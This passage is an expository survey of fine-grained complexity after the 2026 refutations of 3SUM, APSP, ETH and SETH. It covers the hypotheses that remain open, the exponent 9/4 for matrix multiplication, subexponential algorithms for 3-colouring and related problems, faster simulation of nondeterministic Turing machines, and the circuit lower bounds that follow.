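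The conclusion that CNF-SAT with polynomially many clauses has no fine-grained reduction to 3SUM now has a better basis. Because 3SUM now has a truly subquadratic algorithm, such a reduction would give an algorithm for CNF-SAT faster than exhaustive search, which the CNF-SAT hypothesis rules out. The earlier argument from short proofs needed the stronger, nondeterministic version of this hypothesis. If the CNF-SAT hypothesis includes randomized algorithms, the new argument also rules out randomized reductions. The earlier argument could not, because Williams had shown in 2016 that a randomized verifier can check the number of satisfying assignments in about 2^(n/2) steps.

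In hindsight, the short proofs for 3SUM and APSP look like a warning that their hypotheses might be false. Both problems also had fast algorithms in a model that counts only comparisons. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that CNF-SAT and OV have neither property, which suggests that refuting their hypotheses may require other techniques. But k-SAT had no such short proofs either, and SETH was refuted about three weeks later.

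### The hypotheses that still stand

A hypothesis can support one of SETH's old lower bounds only if the problem it assumes to be hard reduces to the problem the bound is about. Most of the surviving hypotheses have no known reduction of this kind.

| Problem | What the open hypothesis excludes | SETH's old bounds that it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Online matrix-vector multiplication | O(n^(3−ε)) total time | None known |
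| k-SUM for even k ≥ 4 | O(n^(k/2−ε)) time | Bases of exponentials in treewidth |
| 3SUM-Indexing | Near-constant query time with O(n^(2−ε)) space | None known |
| Triangles through every edge of a sparse graph | O(m^(4/3−ε)) time for m edges | None known |
| Boolean matrix multiplication | Combinatorial algorithms with O(n^(3−ε)) time | None known |
| k-Clique in ordinary graphs | Time below n^(3k/4) by a fixed power of n | A weaker bound for k-Dominating Set |
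| k-Clique in hypergraphs | The same proportional saving for every h | OV in moderate dimension, edit distance, diameter |

In online matrix-vector multiplication, an algorithm receives an n × n matrix of zeros and ones, which it may preprocess. Then n vectors arrive one at a time, and it must multiply each by the matrix before seeing the next. If all the vectors arrived together, they would form a second matrix and fast matrix multiplication would apply. The conjecture that the total time must be close to n³ implies lower bounds for many problems on changing data. Researchers still use it, as in *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (November 2026), which concerns networks where every connection has a time and a route must use its connections in chronological order. Under the conjecture, no algorithm for these networks can both process changes in sublinear time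 and answer queries in subquadratic time.

Variants of the conjecture that give an early hint about the coming vectors are false when the hint is small, so part of the bound for dynamic attention no longer follows either. Their refutation also weakens a bound for data structures that estimate distances in a changing graph and answer queries almost instantly. The hinted conjectures used to rule out every update time polynomially below n² for these structures, but according to Majdoddin, the remaining cases rule out only update times up to about n^1.82.

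For k-SUM, it matters whether k is even or odd. With five lists of n numbers, the standard algorithm forms two lists of n² pair sums and combines them with the fifth list in n³ steps. Chan and colleagues improved on this by treating the problem as 3SUM with lists of unequal length. With four lists, the algorithm only has to match the two lists of pair sums, which takes little longer than writing them down. A faster algorithm would have to avoid listing the sums. The Hyperclique Hypothesis no longer supports a lower bound for 4-SUM. If the k-SUM Hypothesis holds for even k, Lampis's theorem still gives the treewidth bounds that SETH used to give for problems such as Independent Set.

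The 3SUM-Indexing problem is to preprocess two lists of n numbers so that one can quickly decide whether a number from the first list and a number from the second add up to a query number. Storing all n² sums makes this easy. The conjecture is that near-constant query time requires close to n² space. In 2019 Tsvi Kopelowitz and Ely Porat refuted a stronger form, which said that even slightly sublinear query time requires close to n² space.

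The triangle problem is to decide, for each edge of a graph, whether it lies in a triangle. The algorithm for 3SUM and APSP solves this only when one of three groups of vertices is much smaller than the other two. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest the balanced case as a new starting point for lower bounds, because many old reductions from 3SUM passed through it. The later steps of those reductions still work, so assuming that the balanced case is hard would restore many bounds for data structures and changing graphs. However, the main evidence for that assumption was the belief that 3SUM and APSP are hard.

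### Combinatorial algorithms

Another way to save a hypothesis is to restrict it to combinatorial algorithms, roughly those that avoid the algebraic cancellations of fast matrix multiplication. The restriction is reasonable for practical purposes, since the new algebraic algorithms have enormous hidden constants.

Combinatorial algorithms for multiplying matrices of zeros and ones, when only the positions of the product's positive entries are needed, still take close to n³ time. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n^3 / 2^(Ω(√log n)) Time* (November 2026) improves on a 2024 algorithm that had the seventh root of log n in place of the square root. For n = 2^100, with hidden constants set to 1, the saving rises from a factor of about 4 to about 1000. The saving still grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

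For 3SUM, the restriction may not help, because Chan and colleagues found a truly subquadratic algorithm that uses no matrix multiplication.

One could also restrict SETH to combinatorial algorithms. Most fine-grained reductions are combinatorial, so this would restore many of the old bounds, including the one for OV in low dimension, but only against such algorithms. The restricted hypothesis would presumably exclude the interpolation and tensor networks used in the original refutations of ETH. But "combinatorial" has no agreed definition, and someone would have to decide whether the elementary proof by Mazor and Pass counts. If the hypothesis survived only because of the definition chosen, it would not be a good reason to stop looking for a faster algorithm.

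### Cliques and the matrix multiplication exponent

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest number such that one can multiply two n × n matrices in n^(ω+o(1)) arithmetic operations. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) cites an OpenAI paper of September 24, which proved that the exponent for complex matrices is below 2.258, and the paper of October 2, which lowered the bound to 9/4. On November 24 OpenAI published a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4, according to Techkoll's *OpenAI hävdar i ny preprint att matrismultiplikationens exponent är exakt 9/4* (2026). This settles a question that had been open for 57 years.

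This lower bound depends on no hypothesis, which is rare for so central a problem. But it applies only to the number of arithmetic operations, so it does not cover every program that multiplies matrices of zeros and ones.

The result also shows that Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture, which would have refuted the Set Cover Conjecture, is false in general, because it implies that ω = 2. The argument against the Set Cover Conjecture could still succeed, however, because it needs Strassen's claim only for one particular family of tensors.

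Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak showed in 1985 that k-Clique in ordinary graphs can be solved in n^(ωk/3) steps when k is divisible by 3. This bound is now n^(3k/4), and the k-clique hypothesis is that no algorithm improves on it by a fixed power of n. The lower bound on ω does not prove the hypothesis, because finding a clique might be easier than multiplying matrices.

This hypothesis recovers part of SETH's bound for k-Dominating Set. The reduction from k-Clique makes k copies of the n vertices and joins all vertices within each copy. As in the reduction from CNF-SAT, a guard for each copy forces the solution to include one vertex from every copy. For every vertex u in a copy and every other copy, the reduction adds a checking vertex adjacent to everything in u's copy except u, and to the neighbours of u in the other copy. If the solution includes u, it can dominate this checking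 vertex only by including a neighbour of u from the other copy. The k chosen vertices therefore dominate the whole graph exactly when they form a clique.

For fixed k, the new graph has only a constant factor more vertices. Under the k-clique hypothesis, k-Dominating Set therefore needs close to n^(3k/4) steps when k is divisible by 3. For k = 12, this bound is n^9, whereas SETH gave n^12.

The exponent 9/4 also affects the triangle problem in sparse graphs. The best known algorithm takes m^(2ω/(ω+1)) steps, which would be m^(4/3) if ω were 2. With ω = 9/4, it takes m^(18/13), or about m^1.385, so the hypothesized exponent of 4/3 no longer matches the algorithm's. One could conjecture the larger exponent instead, but that would be a riskier assumption.

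### Faster algorithms or lost evidence?

Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the refutation of the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses "a great success for fine-grained complexity". A reduction that researchers proved to show hardness becomes an algorithm once its target turns out to be easy, so one new method could speed up dozens of problems at once. Alman and Vassilevska Williams now want reductions that preserve more of the speedup, which hardly mattered when people used reductions only to prove hardness. Fischer adds that the hypotheses were never dogmas, but marked the frontier of known algorithms and showed where to concentrate effort.

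A less cheerful reading is that the field has lost most of its evidence that anything is hard. Gasarch wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that three of his favourite assumptions "had a bad month". He had already raised the main worry in his old notes. There he argued that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and that this was a better reason to believe P ≠ NP than the many failed attempts to find one. He wished for a comparable theorem about 3SUM, APSP or ETH but doubted that one was possible. He now proposes replacing the APSP conjecture with one whose exponent is 2.5. He ends his list of responses by suggesting that the refutations are good news, then adds "Yeah(?)".

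The right reading depends on the direction of the reductions. Many problems are equivalent to APSP or 3SUM, or reduce to them, and these gained faster algorithms in the autumn. The reductions behind SETH's lower bounds mostly ran only from CNF-SAT to problems such as OV and edit distance, so refuting SETH made none of those problems easier. Fischer's view that hypotheses mark a frontier still makes sense here, since a faster algorithm for edit distance would also have to beat exhaustive search on CNF-SAT. But a frontier can move, and it is a weaker reason to give up on finding a better algorithm than most people took SETH to be.

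## What does the refutation prove without any assumption?

For 25 years, researchers proved theorems of the form "if ETH is false, then X". Readers usually took such a theorem as a reason to believe ETH, because X seemed implausible or out of reach. Since October 2026, every such X has been proven. Many of these results state that faster algorithms exist, and others are lower bounds that now hold without any hypothesis.

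### Problems that now have subexponential algorithms

A 3-colouring of a graph gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. To express the problem as 3-SAT, one uses three variables for each vertex v, which we can call r_v, g_v and b_v for red, green and blue. The clauses are:

- for each vertex, (r_v or g_v or b_v), so that v has a colour
- for each vertex, (not r_v or not g_v) and the same for the other two pairs, so that v has only one colour
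- for each edge between u and v, (not r_u or not r_v) and the same for green and blue

The 3-colourings of a graph with n vertices and m edges can be encoded as a formula with 3n variables and 4n + 3m clauses. A triangle gives nine variables and 21 clauses. Six of the 512 assignments satisfy the formula, one for each way of giving the three corners different colours. The 2026 algorithms therefore count the 3-colourings of any graph in time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))). If the number of edges is at most a constant times n, the log log n factor disappears. ETH had ruled out every 2^(o(n)) algorithm for this problem.

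Independent Set needs one more step, because the solution must have a certain size. One variable per vertex records whether the vertex is chosen, and one clause per edge forbids choosing both ends. A circuit with O(n) gates then counts the chosen vertices in binary and compares the total with the target. The formula still has O(n) variables, so the running time has the same form. Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of vertices that touches every edge, gets the same running time, because the vertices outside a vertex cover form an independent set. If the cover may have at most k vertices, a classical preprocessing step leaves a graph with at most 2k vertices, so the problem takes 2^(o(k)) time, up to a polynomial factor. ETH had also ruled this out.

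*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* adds k-Set Cover, in which each set has at most k elements, to the list. An instance with M sets becomes a formula with one variable per set and one clause per element. This formula has at most kM literals, so the time is 2^(o(M)). This does not refute the Set Cover Conjecture, which measures time by the number of elements, because there can be far more sets than elements.

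Problems with other kinds of Boolean constraints are even easier to translate. In 1-in-3-SAT, exactly one of the three variables in each constraint must be true. Five of the eight combinations violate this, and each can be excluded by one clause of width 3, without new variables. Brunner and colleagues use this translation for every fixed set of Boolean constraints, so all such problems now have 2^(o(n))-time algorithms.

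All these problems belong to SNP or to its extension with size limits. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had connected SNP to 3-SAT. Roughly, a problem in SNP asks whether one can choose some sets or relations so that a fixed condition holds for every small group of elements. In 3-colouring, the condition applies to single vertices and pairs of vertices. Like the sparsification lemma, the translations may produce up to 2^(εn) formulas, for any ε > 0, as long as each has only O(n) variables and clauses.

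Problems that require a connected solution do not seem to fit. A condition that holds for every small group of vertices still holds after deleting a vertex, but deleting the middle vertex of a three-vertex path disconnects it. Paired Domination, where the chosen vertices must dominate the graph and also form pairs of neighbours, has the same difficulty. Recording the partners takes about n log n variables, as encoding connectivity does.

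### Simulating a machine that guesses

A Turing machine is a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes, moving each tape's head by at most one cell per step. A nondeterministic machine may also guess a bit at each step, and it accepts its input if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. An ordinary machine can simulate T steps of a nondeterministic one in 2^(O(T)) time by trying every sequence of guesses.

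Richard Lipton conjectured that 2^(εT) steps are enough for every ε > 0. He discussed the question in the blog post *How Fast Can We Simulate Guessing* (2010), where a commenter called the problem "severely ETH-hard". *Improved simulation of nondeterministic Turing machines*, by Kalyanasundaram, Lipton and colleagues, avoids part of the search, but this improves only the constant in the exponent.

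Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Bernardo Subercaseaux of Carnegie Mellon University observed that the new SAT algorithms give a simulation in time

2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T))),

as Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity. This proves Lipton's conjecture, since the exponent is o(T). On November 10, Carmen Strassle and Subercaseaux improved the bound to 2^(O(T/√(log T))) in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*.

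Strassle and Subercaseaux prove both bounds by cutting the machine's run into short periods. Translating the whole run directly into 3-SAT would not give either bound, because the most compact known translation has on the order of T log T variables. The SAT algorithm would then take time 2^(O(T√(log T))), which is slower than trying all the guesses.

If a machine with two tapes runs for a million steps, we can divide the run into periods of 1,000 steps and the tapes into blocks of 1,000 cells. By a theorem of John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant, we can assume that a head moves to a neighbouring block only at the end of a period, if we allow a constant-factor increase in time and in the number of tapes. At each of the 999 boundaries between periods, each head then moves one block left or right, or stays in its block. The simulation tries every possible pattern of these moves. There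 are 3^1998 patterns, or about 2^3167, compared with 2^1,000,000 sequences of guesses.

The pattern determines which earlier period last changed each block. The formula therefore does not have to encode the search for where its data come from, and that search is what makes the usual translation long. For each period of b steps, a circuit with O(b log b) gates checks that the machine's rules lead from the contents at the start to the contents at the end. The T/b circuits together need O(T log b) variables. If b is about √(log T), there are 2^(O(T/√(log T))) patterns, and the SAT algorithm takes time 2^(O(T log log T/√(log T))) on each.

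Strassle and Subercaseaux remove the remaining log log T by skipping the translation into 3-SAT. They can do this because the 2026 methods also handle constraints that each involve up to n^0.9 of the n variables, as long as the average number of constraints per variable is bounded. The circuits for the periods fit this description, and they share only O(T) variables. Any faster algorithm for such constraints would speed up the simulation by as much. The method can also count accepting sequences of guesses.

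Lipton also conjectured in his post that a quantum computer could simulate a machine with k tapes and an alphabet of a symbols in about a^(kT/4) steps. This is now trivially true because a quantum computer can run the new deterministic simulation.

The simulation would fail if the machine could consult an oracle, a black box that answers certain questions in one step. Suppose the oracle recognizes a single secret string of T bits. A nondeterministic machine can guess the string and check it in about T steps, but a deterministic machine may have to ask about almost all 2^T strings. Lipton's conjecture is therefore false relative to some oracles, and even relative to a random one. Any proof of the conjecture must use the details of how a Turing machine computes, as the circuits for the periods do.

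A simulation in time 2^(O(√T)) was already known for single-tape machines, so the new theorem matters only for machines with several tapes. It does not speed up every search problem, because T includes the time to read the input and check the guess. For the Travelling Salesman problem with n cities, this takes at least about n² steps.

### How a fast algorithm can prove a lower bound

A faster algorithm for one problem can prove that another problem is hard. Igor Oliveira's survey *Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds* (2013) gives an example. If P = NP, then some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits. If every such problem had polynomial-size circuits, P = NP would put them all in P, which contradicts the theorem that more time lets one solve more problems.

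Ryan Williams found a method that needs a much smaller improvement in SAT algorithms. It yields hard problems in E^NP, the class that allows exponential time and an NP subroutine. The argument is by contradiction:

1. A known theorem provides a problem L that a nondeterministic machine can solve in time 2^n but not in time o(2^n).
2. For each input x of length n, one can translate L into a 3-SAT formula with 2^n clauses, up to a polynomial factor. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the answer for x is yes. Nobody needs to write it down, because a small circuit computes clause number j from j.
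3. Suppose that every problem in E^NP has small circuits. Finding the i-th bit of the formula's first satisfying assignment is such a problem. If the formula is satisfiable, some small circuit C therefore computes every bit of an exponentially long assignment.
4. A nondeterministic machine can guess C. To check it, the machine builds a larger circuit that takes a clause number j, computes the clause, looks up its three variables with three copies of C, and outputs true if the clause is false. The guess is correct exactly when no j makes this larger circuit output true.
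5. That is a satisfiability problem with only n + O(log n) inputs. If a SAT algorithm beats 2^n by more than any polynomial factor on such circuits, the machine solves L in time o(2^n), which is impossible.

The SAT algorithm must work for the circuit to be checked, so it matters how much larger than C that circuit is. *Local reductions* (Jahanjou, Miles and Viola, 2013) gives a translation for the second step in which each bit of a clause depends on only a constant number of bits of j. The circuit to be checked is then little more than three copies of C.

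The larger the circuits to be ruled out, the faster the SAT algorithm has to be. To prove that some problem in E^NP has no circuits with 3n gates, one has to check circuits with about 9n gates and n inputs, which become 3-SAT formulas with about 10n variables. The algorithm must solve these in less than 2^n time, so on a formula with N variables it may take at most c^N steps for some c below 2^(1/10), or about 1.07. According to Jahanjou and colleagues, Eli Ben-Sasson and Viola proved this implication when the fastest deterministic algorithm took about 1.33^N steps. Ruling out circuits with 100n gates would require a running time of about 2^(N/301). Ruling out circuits with kn gates for every constant k would require 3-SAT to be solvable in 2^(εN) time for every ε > 0, which means that ETH is false.

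### Which lower bounds now hold

The first three rows of the table give the results of Jahanjou and colleagues for SAT. Williams had already proved the first of these in a different way. The last two rows show what would follow from a stronger SAT algorithm.

| Algorithm assumed | What follows | Known to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT in time 2^(εn) for every ε > 0 (ETH is false) | Some problem in E^NP has no linear-size circuits | Yes |
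| k-SAT in time 2^(εn) for every k, with a single ε < 1 (SETH is false) | Some problem in E^NP has no linear-size series-parallel circuits | Yes |
| SAT with clauses of width n^α, for some α > 0, in time 2^(n−cn/log log n) for every c | Some problem in E^NP has no linear-size circuits of logarithmic depth | No |
| 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))) | Some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits | No |
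| SAT for circuits of any polynomial size, faster than 2^n by more than any polynomial factor | Some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits | No |

Anthropic's algorithm and OpenAI's are both deterministic and take 2^(o(n)) time on 3-SAT, so they meet the first condition. This proves that some problem in E^NP has no circuits with cn gates, for any constant c. The known running times do not meet the third condition, because they are no better than exhaustive search for clauses as wide as n^α. The conclusion in that row still holds, because a problem without linear-size circuits has no linear-size circuits of logarithmic depth.

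The conclusion in the second row follows from the first in the same way. Having it as a separate result was useful before 2026 because refuting SETH seemed easier than refuting ETH. Series-parallel circuits have wiring that resembles components joined end to end or side by side, and Valiant singled them out in 1977 as a target for lower bounds. His method turns a linear-size series-parallel circuit into an OR of 2^(n/d) k-SAT formulas, where d can be any constant and k depends only on d. If k-SAT could be solved in time 2^(0.9n) for every k, one could choose d = 20 and decide satisfiability for the circuit in time 2^(0.95n). *Computations with polynomial evaluation oracle* (2023) notes that Carmosino and colleagues weakened the condition further, requiring only that Nondeterministic SETH fail. The 2026 algorithms also refute Nondeterministic SETH.

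The new running times give a slightly stronger result than the old theorems guaranteed. For a guessed circuit with s gates, where s is at least n, the satisfiability check takes time 2^(O(s/√(log s))). This is below 2^(n/2) when s is δn√(log n) for a small enough constant δ, so the argument also excludes circuits of that size. Wu and Wang's circuit lower bounds also cover other kinds of gates.

These are modest results about a very large class. Complexity theorists expect some problems in E^NP to need circuits of exponential size, and the new theorem rules out only circuits of barely more than linear size. The problem it proves hard is also artificial, namely computing one bit of the first satisfying assignment of an exponentially long formula. The proof is remarkable because it needed an algorithm and because its main ingredient is the same result that removed the basis for so many conditional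 bounds.

### Orthogonal Vectors in constant depth

Lower bounds for a weaker model of computation can also avoid hypotheses. One example is Chukhin's bound for k-Dominating Set in constant-depth circuits, which follows from a bound for k-OV, the version of OV with k lists of n vectors. A depth-three circuit with on the order of n^k·d gates can solve k-OV by exhaustive search when the vectors have d coordinates. An OR gate covers all choices of one vector from each list, an AND gate for each choice covers the coordinates, and an OR gate for each coordinate of each choice checks that some chosen vector has a 0 there.

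Chukhin proved that this circuit is nearly optimal. For every fixed depth, every k ≥ 2 and every ε > 0, circuits of that depth need at least n^(k−ε) gates to solve k-OV when the vectors have (log n)^K coordinates, where the constant K depends on the depth, k and ε. Earlier work by Tameem Choudhury, Nutan Limaye and colleagues required vectors with n^ε coordinates and bounded the number of wires rather than gates. Daniel Kane and Williams proved the OV conjecture for formulas and branching programs in 2019.

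The proof starts from hypercliques, the cliques of a hypergraph whose hyperedges have r vertices each. Suppose a circuit detects hypercliques of l vertices among m vertices. Chukhin takes a random hypergraph with slightly too few hyperedges to contain such a hyperclique, picks l vertices at random, and fixes every input except the hyperedges missing among these l vertices. With high probability, the hypergraph then contains a hyperclique of l vertices exactly when all these missing hyperedges are added, so the circuit's output equals the product of their variables, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

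Every gate also computes a polynomial in these variables, because x AND y is xy, and x OR y is x + y − xy. Each input variable involves only r vertices, but the product at the output involves all l. So some gate must combine two terms that each involve at most s of the chosen vertices into one that involves more than s, where s is a fixed fraction of l. Chukhin shows that any particular gate does this with very small probability, roughly 1/m for each vertex involved, because the circuit was fixed before the vertices were chosen. The circuit must therefore have very many gates.

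A large gate might still produce terms for a huge number of vertex sets at once. A theorem by Avishay Tal rules this out for constant-depth circuits. Tal proved that when such a circuit's function is written as a sum of Fourier terms, nearly all the weight lies on terms with few variables.

The reduction to k-OV works like the one from hypergraph cliques to OV, but each list has a vector for every set of l/k vertices. Each list therefore has about n = m^(l/k) vectors, and trying all m^l sets of l vertices corresponds to trying all n^k choices of vectors. The dimension is about m^r. For the dimension to be only a power of log n, l must grow as a power of m, but earlier bounds covered only hypercliques of constant size.

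The bound for hypercliques is close to exhaustive search only when r is large. For slowly growing l, it is about m^(c·l) gates, where c is 0.25 for ordinary graphs, 0.385 for r = 3 and 0.945 for r = 100. The reduction to k-OV can use a large r, so the final exponent is nearly k.

The theorem does not cover the low-dimension OV hypothesis, because K is not 1 and may grow as ε shrinks. Chukhin proved a bound for vectors with a constant times log n coordinates only at depth three. At that depth, OV with two lists needs on the order of n² wires once the dimension is at least (1 + η) log n, for any fixed η > 0. This settled a conjecture of Kane and Williams.

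None of this extends to general algorithms, because Tal's theorem fails for circuits of unrestricted depth. Such circuits can easily decide whether an odd number of inputs are 1. Apart from a constant, the Fourier expansion of that function has all its weight on the term that contains every variable.

A bound for unrestricted circuits would also apply to general algorithms, since a Turing machine that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit with O(T log T) gates. But if Chukhin's bound of n^(Ω(k)) gates for cliques held for unrestricted circuits with k growing with n, it would prove P ≠ NP.
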